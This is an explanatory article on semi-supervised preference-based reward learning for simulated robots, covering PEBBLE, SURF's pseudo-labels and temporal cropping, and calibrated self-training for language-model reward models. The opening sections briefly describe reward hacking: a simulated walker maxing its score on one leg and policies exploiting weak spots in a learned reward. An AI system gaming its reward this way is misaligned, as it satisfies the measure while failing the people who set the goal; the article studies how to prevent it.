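# Semi-supervised reward learning for robots: pseudo-labels and data augmentation when preference labels are scarce

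## How robots learn a reward from comparisons, and why labels run short

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot without a hand-written formula for what it should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the policy picks the robot's actions, the environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, and that formula is often flawed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a simulated walker trained on its benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. In preference-based methods, a teacher instead watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one, and a neural network called the reward model learns to give each state and action a number that agrees with the teacher's choices.

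Comparisons are easy to make, but each one takes a person's time. Semi-supervised reward learning supplements a small number of comparisons by training the reward model on pairs of clips that nobody has compared. Its founding results date from 2022 to 2024.

A segment is a short stretch of behavior, typically 50 time steps of states (joint angles, speeds, object positions) and actions (motor commands). A preference label records whether the teacher judged the first segment in a pair better, the second better, or the two equal. The label budget is the number of preference labels available for a training run.

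### One round of online learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the basic loop to deep neural networks. Most semi-supervised methods build on PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that uses the same loop, for example to train a simulated walker with a budget of 1,400 labels.

The policy controls the walker for 20,000 time steps, roughly 20 episodes. A replay buffer stores each step's state, action, next state and the reward predicted by the reward model. In the feedback session that follows, the algorithm cuts segments out of the buffer, forms candidate pairs and keeps 140 of them, by default the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty. The teacher labels all 140, and the reward model trains on these and all earlier labels. The algorithm then uses the updated model to recompute every reward in the buffer.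 The policy trains on random samples from the buffer while it gathers the next 20,000 steps. This cycle repeats until the label budget runs out after ten sessions.

This is online learning, in which the robot produces new behavior as it learns. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting labels during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. If the policy drifts toward a behavior that the reward model overrates, clips of that behavior enter the buffer, and the teacher can rank them lower in a later session.

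*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) still uses this loop. It keeps the buffer, the alternating updates and the policy-learning algorithm, but the teacher is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text together.

### From a comparison to a number

The teacher compares whole segments, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 rule for paired comparisons, connects the two. Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward model's output at step $t$, and $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the first and second segment. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the second is

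$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}.$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the teacher's actual answer. With $y=0$ for "first better", $y=1$ for "second better" and $y=0.5$ for "equal", the loss for one pair is

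$$L = -(1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] - y\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0].$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first segment an average of 0.30 per step and the second an average of 0.34. Over 50 steps, the sums are 15 and 17, a difference of 2, so the predicted probability that the second segment wins is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If the teacher picks the second, the loss is $-\log 0.88$, about 0.13. If the teacher picks the first, it is $-\log 0.12$, about 2.13. A label of "equal" gives the average of the two losses, 1.13.

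Small differences in reward per step add up to confident predictions over a whole segment. PEBBLE's reward model can output anything between −1 and 1, and an average gap of just 0.092 per step yields a probability of 99 percent over 50 steps. A label also doesn't identify which steps made a segment better. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward at any step of the second segment is $P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]-y$, the same value for all 50 steps, so one label pushes the rewards for the whole segment up or down together. The network can only learn which steps matter by training on many different pairs, which is a large part of why reward models need so many labels.

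### PEBBLE's two ideas

An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random. A teacher comparing two clips of a walker twitching on the ground has little basis for choosing between them, so the first labels are mostly wasted. PEBBLE therefore starts by letting the robot explore before anyone labels anything. For the first 10,000 steps, the policy receives an artificial reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the states in the buffer. This reward is highest for states far from those the robot has already visited, so the policy learns to reach a wider range of states, and the teacher has varied behavior to compare in the first session.

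The second idea is to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh behavior and then discard it. These algorithms cope well with a reward that keeps changing, but they need a lot of new experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains on stored steps repeatedly. Each stored step keeps the reward it was given when it entered the buffer, so after a few feedback sessions the buffer holds rewards from several different reward models. PEBBLE fixes this by re-scoring the entire buffer after every update of the reward model.

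In a test on a four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, Lee and colleagues found that re-scoring improved performance significantly and that exploration improved it further. With the same number of labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the benchmark's reward in all three locomotion tasks they tried. However, re-scoring also spreads any mistake in the reward model at once to the rewards for all of the robot's past experience.

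### Learning from a fixed dataset

Running a partly trained policy on a physical robot is slow and can be dangerous. Offline learning avoids this by training only on recorded behavior, so the robot does not run the policy until training is finished. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes one version. The algorithm draws pairs of segments from an existing dataset, and a person compares them. The reward model trains on the answers, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm then produces a policy from the dataset and the learned rewards.

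*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order with 10 labeled pairs and tens of thousands of unlabeled ones. Working offline removes the correction described above, because no new clips arrive in which a teacher could catch the policy exploiting an error.

A good offline score is evidence for a learned reward only on datasets where a constant reward does clearly worse. When Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in common offline datasets with zero or another constant, the resulting policies often did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or better. On such datasets, the score depends on the quality of the recorded behavior and hardly at all on the reward.

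### The scripted teacher

Most experiments in this field use a scripted teacher instead of human labelers. The scripted teacher is a program that adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as preferred. The ground-truth reward is the benchmark's hand-written formula, which is hidden from the learner.

Researchers use a program instead of human labelers because it answers instantly. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that pace, one person would need between 42 and 69 hours to provide the 50,000 labels in PEBBLE's largest budget for a manipulation task. Each learning curve averages ten runs, and every run needs fresh labels because the robot behaves differently each time. With a program, researchers can also score the policy on the same reward that generated the labels.

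That convenience is also a weakness. A scripted teacher would favor the one-legged walker, and the final score would count this as a success. The scripted teacher is also far more consistent than a person. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) called evaluation with only this ideal teacher unrealistic and built variants that are short-sighted, undecided or sometimes mistaken. Scripted labels are not always easier to learn from, either. For one dataset of a hopping robot, Luu and colleagues used existing human labels because none of the methods they compared worked with scripted ones, even in large numbers.

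### The tasks and what their scores mean

Most of the literature uses two collections of simulated tasks. The locomotion tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, and three of them appear often: Walker-walk (a two-legged figure that moves in a plane), Cheetah-run (a faster planar runner) and Quadruped-walk (a four-legged body with 12 actuators). According to Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the episode return, or total reward, runs from 0 to 1,000. They regard any return under 800 as clearly suboptimal. In Cheetah-run, the reward grows in proportion to forward speed up to 10 meters per second, so a return of 500 means an average speed of about 5 meters per second. Walker-walk rewards an upright torso as well as forward speed.

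The manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. Preference-learning experiments use a handful of them: Door Open, Drawer Open, Drawer Close, Window Open, Button Press, Sweep Into, Hammer and Plate Slide. The score here is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the arm completes the task. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) typically counts a success when the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimeters. It uses this measure because the size of the reward does not directly show how well a policy does the task.

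Comparisons between papers are less reliable on Meta-World because its reward functions have changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a new set had overwritten the original without documentation. When they re-ran one multi-task algorithm on ten tasks, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the new rewards and 26 percent with the old. Preference learning is especially exposed to such a change because the scripted teacher computes its labels from the same reward functions. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because every method uses the same version.

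Offline studies also use D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets, including some of hopping and walking robots. Its scores are normalized so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

### Many pairs, few labels

A buffer of $N$ segments contains $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs. After 100,000 time steps, the walker's buffer holds 2,000 separate segments of 50 steps, or 1,999,000 pairs. Labeling them all at four seconds each would take one person about 2,200 hours. A budget of 1,400 labels covers 0.07 percent of the pairs.

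The raw count overstates the shortage. If a teacher never errs, A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, so about 20,000 well-chosen comparisons would be enough to rank all 2,000 segments. But that is still 14 times the budget, and the buffer keeps growing.

Label budgets vary widely between studies. The table includes two more online methods, both based on PEBBLE. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds pseudo-labels and cropped segments, and *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adapts PEBBLE to handle mistaken labels. The last column assumes each comparison takes four seconds.

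| Study | Tasks | Labels per run | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Locomotion | 400 to 1,400 | 27 to 93 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Manipulation | 2,500 to 50,000 | 3 to 56 hours |
| Park and colleagues | Locomotion | 100 to 1,000 | 7 to 67 minutes |
| Park and colleagues | Manipulation | 400 to 10,000 | 27 minutes to 11 hours |
| Cheng and colleagues | Locomotion | 500 to 4,000 | 33 minutes to 4 hours |
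| Cheng and colleagues | Manipulation | 10,000 to 80,000 | 11 to 89 hours |
| Luu and colleagues | Both, offline | 10 | 40 seconds |

The largest label budgets in the table are for a teacher who gets up to 30 percent of the labels wrong. Even when the teacher makes no errors, manipulation tends to need far more labels than locomotion, and providing them can take a person a full working day, which is a lot to ask.

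Unlabeled pairs, by contrast, require no work from the teacher, and Park and colleagues pointed out that the robot's own buffer supplies as many as the algorithm can process. Semi-supervised methods learn from these pairs using three tools. A pseudo-label is a preference label that an algorithm, rather than the teacher, assigns to an unlabeled pair. Augmentation makes altered copies of a segment, for instance by trimming its ends, on the assumption that the teacher's answer would stay the same. A consistency loss is a training term that grows when the reward model's predictions for slightly altered copies of the same input disagree.

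## Pseudo-labels from the reward model's own predictions

The most convenient source of pseudo-labels is the reward model itself. Once it has trained on some of the teacher's answers, it can use the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which segment the teacher would prefer in any pair from the buffer, including pairs that nobody has compared. When a prediction is nearly certain, an algorithm can treat it as the teacher's answer and train the model on it. SURF (Park et al., 2022) added this step to PEBBLE.

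### One training step in SURF

SURF changes only how PEBBLE trains its reward model. In each feedback session, the teacher still labels the pairs for which the model's predictions are least certain. SURF also draws a much larger pool of unlabeled pairs uniformly at random from the buffer. Many of these are easy to judge, such as a clip of walking paired with a clip of a fall.

The reward model then trains on both sets. A single gradient step, which is one small adjustment of the network's weights, goes as follows:

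1. Draw a batch of $B$ labeled pairs and $\mu B$ unlabeled pairs.
2. For each unlabeled pair, predict which segment the teacher would prefer. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ is 0 if the model gives the first segment a probability above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The rule never produces the label "equal".
3. Ignore the pair in this step unless the probability of the favored segment is above the confidence threshold $\tau$.
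4. Cut a random shorter stretch out of both segments in every pair, labeled or not, and keep the pair's label (temporal cropping).
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the shortened pairs, multiply the unlabeled part by a weight $\lambda$, and update the network.

Write $L$ for the cross-entropy loss of one pair and $p_u$ for the probability that the model gives to the favored segment of an unlabeled pair. The full objective is

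$$L^{\text{SSL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\sigma_l^0,\sigma_l^1,y) + \lambda\, L(\sigma_u^0,\sigma_u^1,\hat y)\,\mathbb{1}[p_u>\tau]\Big],$$

where the subscripts $l$ and $u$ mark labeled and unlabeled pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[p_u>\tau]$ is 1 when the pair passes the threshold and 0 when it fails. A failed pair adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the average, so the unlabeled term is small while the model is unsure of most pairs. The algorithm recomputes every pseudo-label at every gradient step. A pair that fails now may pass later, and a pseudo-label can flip if the model's prediction changes.

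| Setting | Value in SURF's experiments on states and actions |
|---|---|
| Threshold $\tau$ | 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah-run; 0.99 for the other tasks |
| Weight $\lambda$ | 1 |
| Unlabeled pairs per labeled pair in a batch, $\mu$ | 4 |
| Pool of unlabeled pairs | 10 times the labeled pairs for budgets of 1,000 labels or more; 100 times for smaller budgets |
| Reward model | Three networks, each with outputs between −1 and 1 |
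| Segment length | 60 steps, cropped to between 45 and 55 |

With either 100 or 1,000 labels, the pool totals about 10,000 unlabeled pairs over a run, or about half a percent of the two million pairs in a walker's buffer after 100,000 steps. Park and colleagues kept it this small to save computing time.

The three networks start from different random weights, and their disagreement identifies uncertain pairs for the teacher to label. Park and colleagues do not specify whether the networks share one pseudo-label or each produce their own, which affects how much the networks can learn from the unlabeled pairs.

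### What it takes to pass the threshold

A threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 sounds strict. Let $\Delta$ be the favored segment's summed reward minus the other segment's. The Bradley-Terry probability is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so a pair passes when

$$\Delta > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The table converts this into an average difference in reward per step. It includes 0.95, a common threshold in image recognition, and covers two segment lengths: the standard one and the 60 steps SURF uses before cropping.

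| Threshold $\tau$ | Required gap $\Delta$ | Average gap per step, 50 steps | Average gap per step, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Rewards can differ by as much as 2 at each step, so the largest possible gap over 50 steps is 100. Gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 are less than 5 and 7 percent of that, respectively, so a small lead at each step is enough to clear either threshold.

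Whether a pair passes the threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the model scores one segment 2.3 higher than the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. If every reward doubles, the model ranks all segments exactly as before, but the difference becomes 4.6 and the probability rises to 0.99, so the pair now passes. Longer segments can also raise the probability. An average difference of 0.05 per step gives a probability of 0.78 over 25 steps, 0.92 over 50 and 0.993 over 100.

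Ordinary training pushes the scale up. Once the network ranks all its labeled pairs correctly, it can still reduce the loss by widening the gaps: the loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. With 100 labels and many passes over them, little limits this except the ±1 bound on the rewards and the number of training steps. The model can therefore become more confident without learning anything new about what the teacher wants.

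A probability of 0.99 means 99 percent accuracy only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. SURF's objective does not check calibration on pairs outside the labeled set. The threshold removes low-confidence pairs, which is useful if the model's mistakes are concentrated there, but it cannot remove mistakes made with high confidence.

### Where the learning signal comes from

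Raising the threshold $\tau$ makes the pseudo-labels safer by restricting them to pairs on which the model is already confident, but those pairs change the model very little. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is again the predicted probability minus the label, so its size for a pseudo-labeled pair is $1-p_u$. That is about 0.01 for a pair that just passes a threshold of 0.99 and about 0.001 for one that just passes 0.999, compared with 0.5 for a labeled pair on which the model is undecided. With $\lambda=1$, the average gradient from unlabeled pairs is therefore at most one-fiftieth the size of that labeled pair's gradient at the lower threshold and one five-hundredth at the higher one.

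This calculation assumes that the model computes the label and the loss on the same segments, but SURF predicts the label on the full 60-step pair and computes the loss on the cropped one. If one segment's predicted reward is 0.077 higher at every step, the full pair just passes the threshold with a probability of 0.99. In a 45-step crop, the total difference in reward shrinks from 4.6 to 3.4, the probability drops to 0.97, and the gradient triples to 0.03.

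The effect is much larger when the lead comes from only a few steps. Suppose two segments look equally good until the last ten steps, when the robot arm in one of them closes the drawer. If the crop keeps only the first 45 steps of each, the predicted probability falls to 0.5 and the gradient rises to 0.5, as large as for a labeled pair that the model rates equally. The update then raises the reward for the movements before the drawer closed, which helps if those movements led to the success but misleads the model if they did not.

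SURF took this arrangement from image recognition. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) predicted an unlabeled image's class from a slightly shifted or flipped copy, then trained the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. It used a threshold of 0.95, seven unlabeled images per labeled one, and a weight of 1. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy depended heavily on the difference between the two copies. With 250 labels, the standard method reached 95.2 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced the heavy distortion with a slight one, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then collapsed to 12 percent, close to guessing. When they predicted labels from unaltered images, the network overfitted to its own guesses.

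SURF resembles both of these failed variants because it predicts labels from unaltered pairs and its crops keep at least three-quarters of each segment. It still improved on PEBBLE, and Park and colleagues found that pseudo-labels helped even without cropping, on Walker-walk with 100 labels and on two manipulation tasks. New answers from the teacher in every session and the higher threshold probably help keep the model from drifting. Altered copies can't fully explain the improvement, because in the test without cropping the model computed the label and the loss on identical segments.

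#### Entropy minimization

Park and colleagues' own explanation is that pseudo-labels push the model toward confident predictions. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction. For a pair with probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 0 at complete certainty. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed adding the entropy of predictions on unlabeled data to the training loss. This relies on the cluster assumption, according to which examples of the same class lie close together and few examples lie between classes. If it holds, a network that is unsure about many examples has probably drawn its boundary through the middle of a cluster. Making it more certain moves the boundary into the empty space between clusters.

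Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, argued that training on a network's own labels has the same effect. He used no threshold. His network recomputed the class of every unlabeled image at each update, and he kept the weight of the unlabeled loss at zero for the first part of training before raising it gradually to 3. On handwritten digits with 600 labels, the test error rate fell by about 41 percent, from 8.6 to 5.0 percent. The average entropy on the test images, which is lower when the network is more confident, fell more, by about 64 percent, from 0.032 to 0.011.

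Pairs of robot segments are less likely than handwritten digits to form clusters with empty space between them. Suppose SURF draws two segments independently from a buffer in which summed rewards have density $f$. The difference between their summed rewards has density $\int f(x)f(x+z)\,dx$ at a value $z$, and for any $f$ this is largest at $z=0$. Near-ties are therefore the most common kind of pair, and the boundary between "first better" and "second better" runs through the most crowded region. A method that forced confident answers on these pairs would often be guessing.

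SURF's threshold avoids this by leaving out near-ties, provided the learned gaps are still small. But it also restricts entropy minimization to pairs with little entropy left. At $p=0.99$ the entropy is 0.056, about 8 percent of its maximum. Entropy minimization describes which way the unlabeled term pushes, but it doesn't explain why such a weak push should visibly change the policy.

#### Repeated passes and shared weights

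Confident pseudo-labels may still affect training partly because the gradients from the labeled pairs also become small. After many passes over the same 100 labels, the model may give the teacher's answer a probability of 0.999, which leaves a gradient of 0.001 per labeled pair. An unlabeled pair that just passes the confidence threshold of 0.99 has a gradient of 0.01, ten times as large. SURF's optimizer, Adam, also rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients do not necessarily produce small changes. The unlabeled pairs matter more once the model has fitted the teacher's labels, when further training on those labels alone would risk overfitting.

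The network also uses the same weights for every state and action, so widening the gap in predicted reward between a clip of walking and a clip of falling raises the reward for walking postures in general, including those in pairs that are too close to pass the threshold. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly can therefore change how it ranks others. This improves the ranking if similar-looking states deserve similar rewards.

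The three networks are another possible source. If SURF averages their rewards before it applies the threshold, a pair can pass when the networks' reward gaps between the two segments are 8, 6 and 1. The third network gives the favored segment a probability of only 0.73, so it receives a gradient of 0.27 and learns from the other two. If each network labels its own pairs, this does not happen. Park and colleagues' experiments show that pseudo-labeling helped but do not separate these effects.

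### How much the settings matter

Park and colleagues varied the three main settings one at a time on Walker-walk with 100 labels, averaging five runs for each value.

Performance changed little when the number of unlabeled pairs per labeled pair varied from 1 to 4. It dropped slightly at 7, the value used in FixMatch, which Park and colleagues attributed to overfitting on the unlabeled data. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 all worked, while 0.95 did worse. They attributed this to a comparison having only two possible answers, which makes a confident guess easier to reach than in image recognition with ten or more classes. The arithmetic above supports this explanation, since a lead of 0.05 per step is enough to pass a threshold of 0.95.

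The weight $\lambda$ had the largest effect of the three. Park and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, used 1 in their main experiments for simplicity, and noted that more tuning would probably improve the results. When the robot learned from camera images instead of joint angles and positions, they reduced $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk and used one unlabeled pair per labeled pair in every task. Grandvalet and Bengio had already found that the weight on unlabeled data protects a model when the cluster assumption fails, which may be why $\lambda$ matters here.

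These tests cover one task and one label budget, so they provide little evidence about manipulation, where SURF used different thresholds for different tasks. In a simulator, researchers can compare thresholds by the ground-truth reward of the resulting policies. Someone training a real robot has no ground-truth reward, so they would have to choose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ by watching the robot or by setting aside some of their few labels for testing.

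### Calibrated confidence in language models

Preference labels are also scarce for language models, whose reward models learn from comparisons of written responses, but unlabeled text is plentiful. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SSRM, which trains the reward model on its own pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold of 0.8. With labels for one-sixteenth of the data, three rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 68.8 to 84.2 percent, compared with 86.2 percent when it had every label. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, which labels single responses as good or bad using a reward cutoff estimated from labeled pairs. A Mistral 7B model trained with SSPO on 611 labeled pairs scored higher on one standard test than models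 trained with rival methods on ten times as many.

Both methods learn one reward for everyone. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the harder case in which users have different preferences and each has labeled only a few comparisons. All users share a pool of unlabeled responses, and the same response can receive a positive pseudo-label for one user and a negative one for another.

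PerSPL labels single responses, which creates a problem that SURF doesn't have. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a model can rank two pairs correctly while scoring the responses to one question at 101 and 100 and those to another at 1 and 0. No single cutoff then separates good responses from bad ones, because the worse response to the first question scores far above the better response to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each labeled pair, which pulls each pair's average toward zero.

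Unlabeled data helped only with this correction. In four settings on two benchmarks, training on unlabeled responses without the penalty reduced accuracy for users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points, while training with it increased accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty alone made almost no difference.

#### Calibration for each user

PerSPL measures confidence with a probability calibrated for each user, rather than the model's raw probability. For each user, it marks all labeled responses as preferred or rejected, then uses isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts a response's score into the estimated probability that this user would prefer it. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. A response gets a positive pseudo-label if its calibrated probability is above $\tau$, a negative one if it is below $1-\tau$, and none in between.

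Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so the same responses pass if every score doubles. PerSPL therefore avoids the dependence on reward scale that affects SURF's threshold. It also works with much lower thresholds, from 0.6 to 0.9. On one benchmark, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, even though a threshold of 0.5 accepts practically every response.

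That insensitivity could also come from a weakness in PerSPL, which fits each curve to the same comparisons that trained the reward model. If the model perfectly separates a user's preferred and rejected responses in those comparisons, the curve becomes a single step from 0 to 1, and nearly every new response counts as certain whatever the threshold. Fitting the curve on separate comparisons would avoid this but use up scarce labels.

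#### A new network in each round

PerSPL trains in rounds, and the first uses only labeled comparisons. At the end of each round, the current model assigns new pseudo-labels to the shared pool for each user. The algorithm then replaces the model with a randomly initialized one, which trains on both the teacher's labels and the fixed set of pseudo-labels.

Starting from random weights changes the size of the gradients that pseudo-labels produce. In SURF, the network that assigned a pseudo-label also trains on it, so it already agrees with the label and the gradient is small. A network with random weights has not yet learned to predict the labels, so they initially produce gradients of ordinary size. The new network does not keep the old one's weights, but it still learns any mistakes in the pseudo-labels until the next round replaces them. Xu and colleagues' ablations do not isolate the effect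 of starting over, so its contribution is unknown.

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL only on English text. Two of their four benchmarks use simulated users, and the other two contain real people's choices between summaries and between chatbot answers. PerSPL had the highest average accuracy on all four, usually by a point or two. On Chatbot Arena, with 25 labeled comparisons per user, it reached 83.0 percent for users in the training set, compared with 81.3 percent for the best alternative.

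Its gains shrank when the unlabeled text came from different sources than the labeled text. In a test with 20 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy rose by 3.2 points when the unlabeled responses came from the same language models as the labeled ones, but by only 0.7 points when they all came from two other models. A robot that learns online faces a similar mismatch, because the teacher's early labels cover clumsy behavior while the buffer gradually fills with better attempts.

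No robot experiment has tested PerSPL's approach. SURF would not need the penalty on average scores, since it labels pairs and any constant offset cancels. It could benefit from calibration, but verifying a high threshold takes many teacher answers. If a teacher checks $n$ randomly chosen pseudo-labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. Confirming that pseudo-labels are 99 percent accurate would therefore take about 300 answers, three times the smallest budget in SURF's main experiments.

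## Temporal cropping and other ways to alter a segment

Augmentation makes more training examples from answers the teacher has already given, whereas checking pseudo-labels uses up answers. SURF does this with temporal cropping, which works only if the teacher's preference would stay the same when both clips start a little later or end a little earlier.

### The cropping algorithm

SURF crops its 60-step segments as follows each time a pair enters a training batch:

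1. Draw one length $H'$ between 45 and 55 steps for both segments.
2. Draw a start point for the first segment between 0 and $60-H'$.
3. Draw a separate start point for the second segment from the same range.
4. Cut $H'$ steps out of each segment, beginning at its start point, and attach the original label.

If the algorithm draws a length of 48 and start offsets of 3 and 11, the network trains on steps 4 to 51 of the first segment and steps 12 to 59 of the second. The algorithm draws new values each time the pair comes up, so the network seldom receives exactly the same input twice, which makes a small set of labels harder to memorize.

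The two crops must be the same length because the Bradley-Terry model sums rewards over time. Suppose every step earns 0.5, and one crop has 55 steps while the other has 45. The sums are 27.5 and 22.5, so the model predicts that the longer crop is preferred with probability 0.993, even though the behavior is equally good. If every step earned −0.5, the model would favor the shorter crop with the same probability. When the lengths are equal, any constant added to every step's reward cancels out.

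The two clips can start at different points because the start point doesn't change the number of steps in the sum. Drawing the start points separately also varies how the clips line up in time. One walker may be in mid-stride when the other is putting a foot down, and the label should hold however their strides line up.

### What one label yields

A crop of length $H'$ can start at $61-H'$ points in each segment, so one labeled pair gives

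$$\sum_{H'=45}^{55}(61-H')^2 = 16^2+15^2+\dots+6^2 = 1{,}441$$

distinct pairs of crops. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need about 96 minutes to give 1,441 real answers.

The crops provide far less information than 1,441 independent labels would. They all reuse one answer from the teacher, so if that answer is wrong, all 1,441 labels are wrong. They also overlap heavily. Even the earliest and latest 45-step crops share the segment's middle 30 steps, which appear in every crop. The first and last steps each appear in only about 10 percent of the crops that SURF draws.

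This limits the kind of overfitting that cropping can prevent. Suppose the reward model fits a label by giving a high reward to three distinctive frames of the winning segment. If those frames are at the very end, most crops lose some or all of them, so the loss rises and training has to spread the reward over more of the segment. The model can still fit the label with only those three frames if they are in the middle, because every crop contains them.

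### When the label survives a crop

When each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, as in the DeepMind Control Suite, SURF's crops can shrink the preferred segment's lead in total reward by at most 15, because they remove at most 15 steps from a segment. A pair with a larger lead therefore keeps its correct label in every crop. If behavior is steady, the label also holds at much smaller leads. For example, a walker that earns 0.8 at every step beats one that earns 0.6 wherever the segments are cropped.

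Cropping can, however, reverse a preference that depends on a short event. Suppose segments A and B each have 60 steps. A earns a reward of 1 in each of its last 5 steps and nothing before, while B earns 0.05 at every step, so A has the higher total, 5 to 3. In a 50-step crop, B's total is always 2.5, so A's crop must include at least three of its five rewarded steps to stay ahead. Only 3 of the 11 possible crops of A do.

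| Crop length | Start points in A | B's sum | Crops in which A still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 16 | 2.25 | 19% |
| 50 | 11 | 2.50 | 27% |
| 55 | 6 | 2.75 | 50% |

Averaged over all 11 lengths, A wins in about 30 percent of crops. In the other 70 percent, SURF trains on a label that contradicts the ground-truth reward. On the 50-step crops, a reward model that matched the ground-truth reward exactly would have an average loss of 1.72, while a model that gave every step the same reward would have a loss of 0.69. For this pair, cropping therefore pushes the model away from the correct reward.

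As in the earlier drawer example, the crops raise the reward for the steps before the event. This can still help if those steps led to the success, because a policy learns faster when it receives some reward before reaching the goal.

#### Which tasks resemble the example

The example fits manipulation tasks in which one brief event decides the outcome, such as Button Press, Drawer Close, Window Open and Sweep Into. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes Sweep Into as having sparse success signals and being particularly fragile when some labels are wrong. It contrasts this task with Cheetah-run, where the robot earns reward throughout the episode.

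The problem is less severe in the benchmarks for two reasons. Meta-World's reward functions give partial credit for progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the object, so the scripted teacher's sums seldom depend on five steps alone. A closed drawer also tends to stay closed, so only segments that end soon after it closes look like A, and later segments contain many successful steps.

A human teacher may not give partial credit. Someone who checks only whether the drawer closes labels pairs much as in the example. The same problem could arise in locomotion if a clip of good walking ends in a fall. A person might prefer a slower walker that stays upright, and every crop that cuts out the fall would then teach the model that the slower gait is better.

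#### Close pairs

Cropping can also reverse labels when no single event decides the outcome. Suppose one walker averages a reward of 0.62 per step and another averages 0.60, so their totals over 60 steps are 37.2 and 36. If a crop removes 15 steps in which the first walker averaged 0.72 and the second 0.60, the totals fall to 26.4 and 27, which puts the second walker ahead.

PEBBLE and SURF tend to select close pairs like this one for the teacher to label, because they choose the pairs on which their reward networks disagree most. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified model in which each network's estimate of a segment's total reward equals the true value plus random error. In that model, the networks disagree more when the two segments' true total rewards are closer.

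They then tested a simulated teacher that guessed whenever the returns of the two episodes behind a pair differed by less than 30 percent of the recent average return. On four locomotion tasks, this teacher could tell apart only 24 to 36 percent of the pairs chosen by disagreement. Those figures describe whole episodes rather than crops, but they suggest that many labeled pairs are close enough for a crop to change the winner. Pseudo-labeled pairs are probably less exposed, since SURF accepts only those with a clear predicted gap. (Consistency losses have a related problem with near-identical segments that have opposite labels.)

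### How much cropping helped

Park and colleagues tested each part of SURF separately on Walker-walk with 100 labels, averaging five runs. Cropping alone improved PEBBLE, and so did pseudo-labels alone, which made it learn faster and reach a higher final return. Combining the two worked best.

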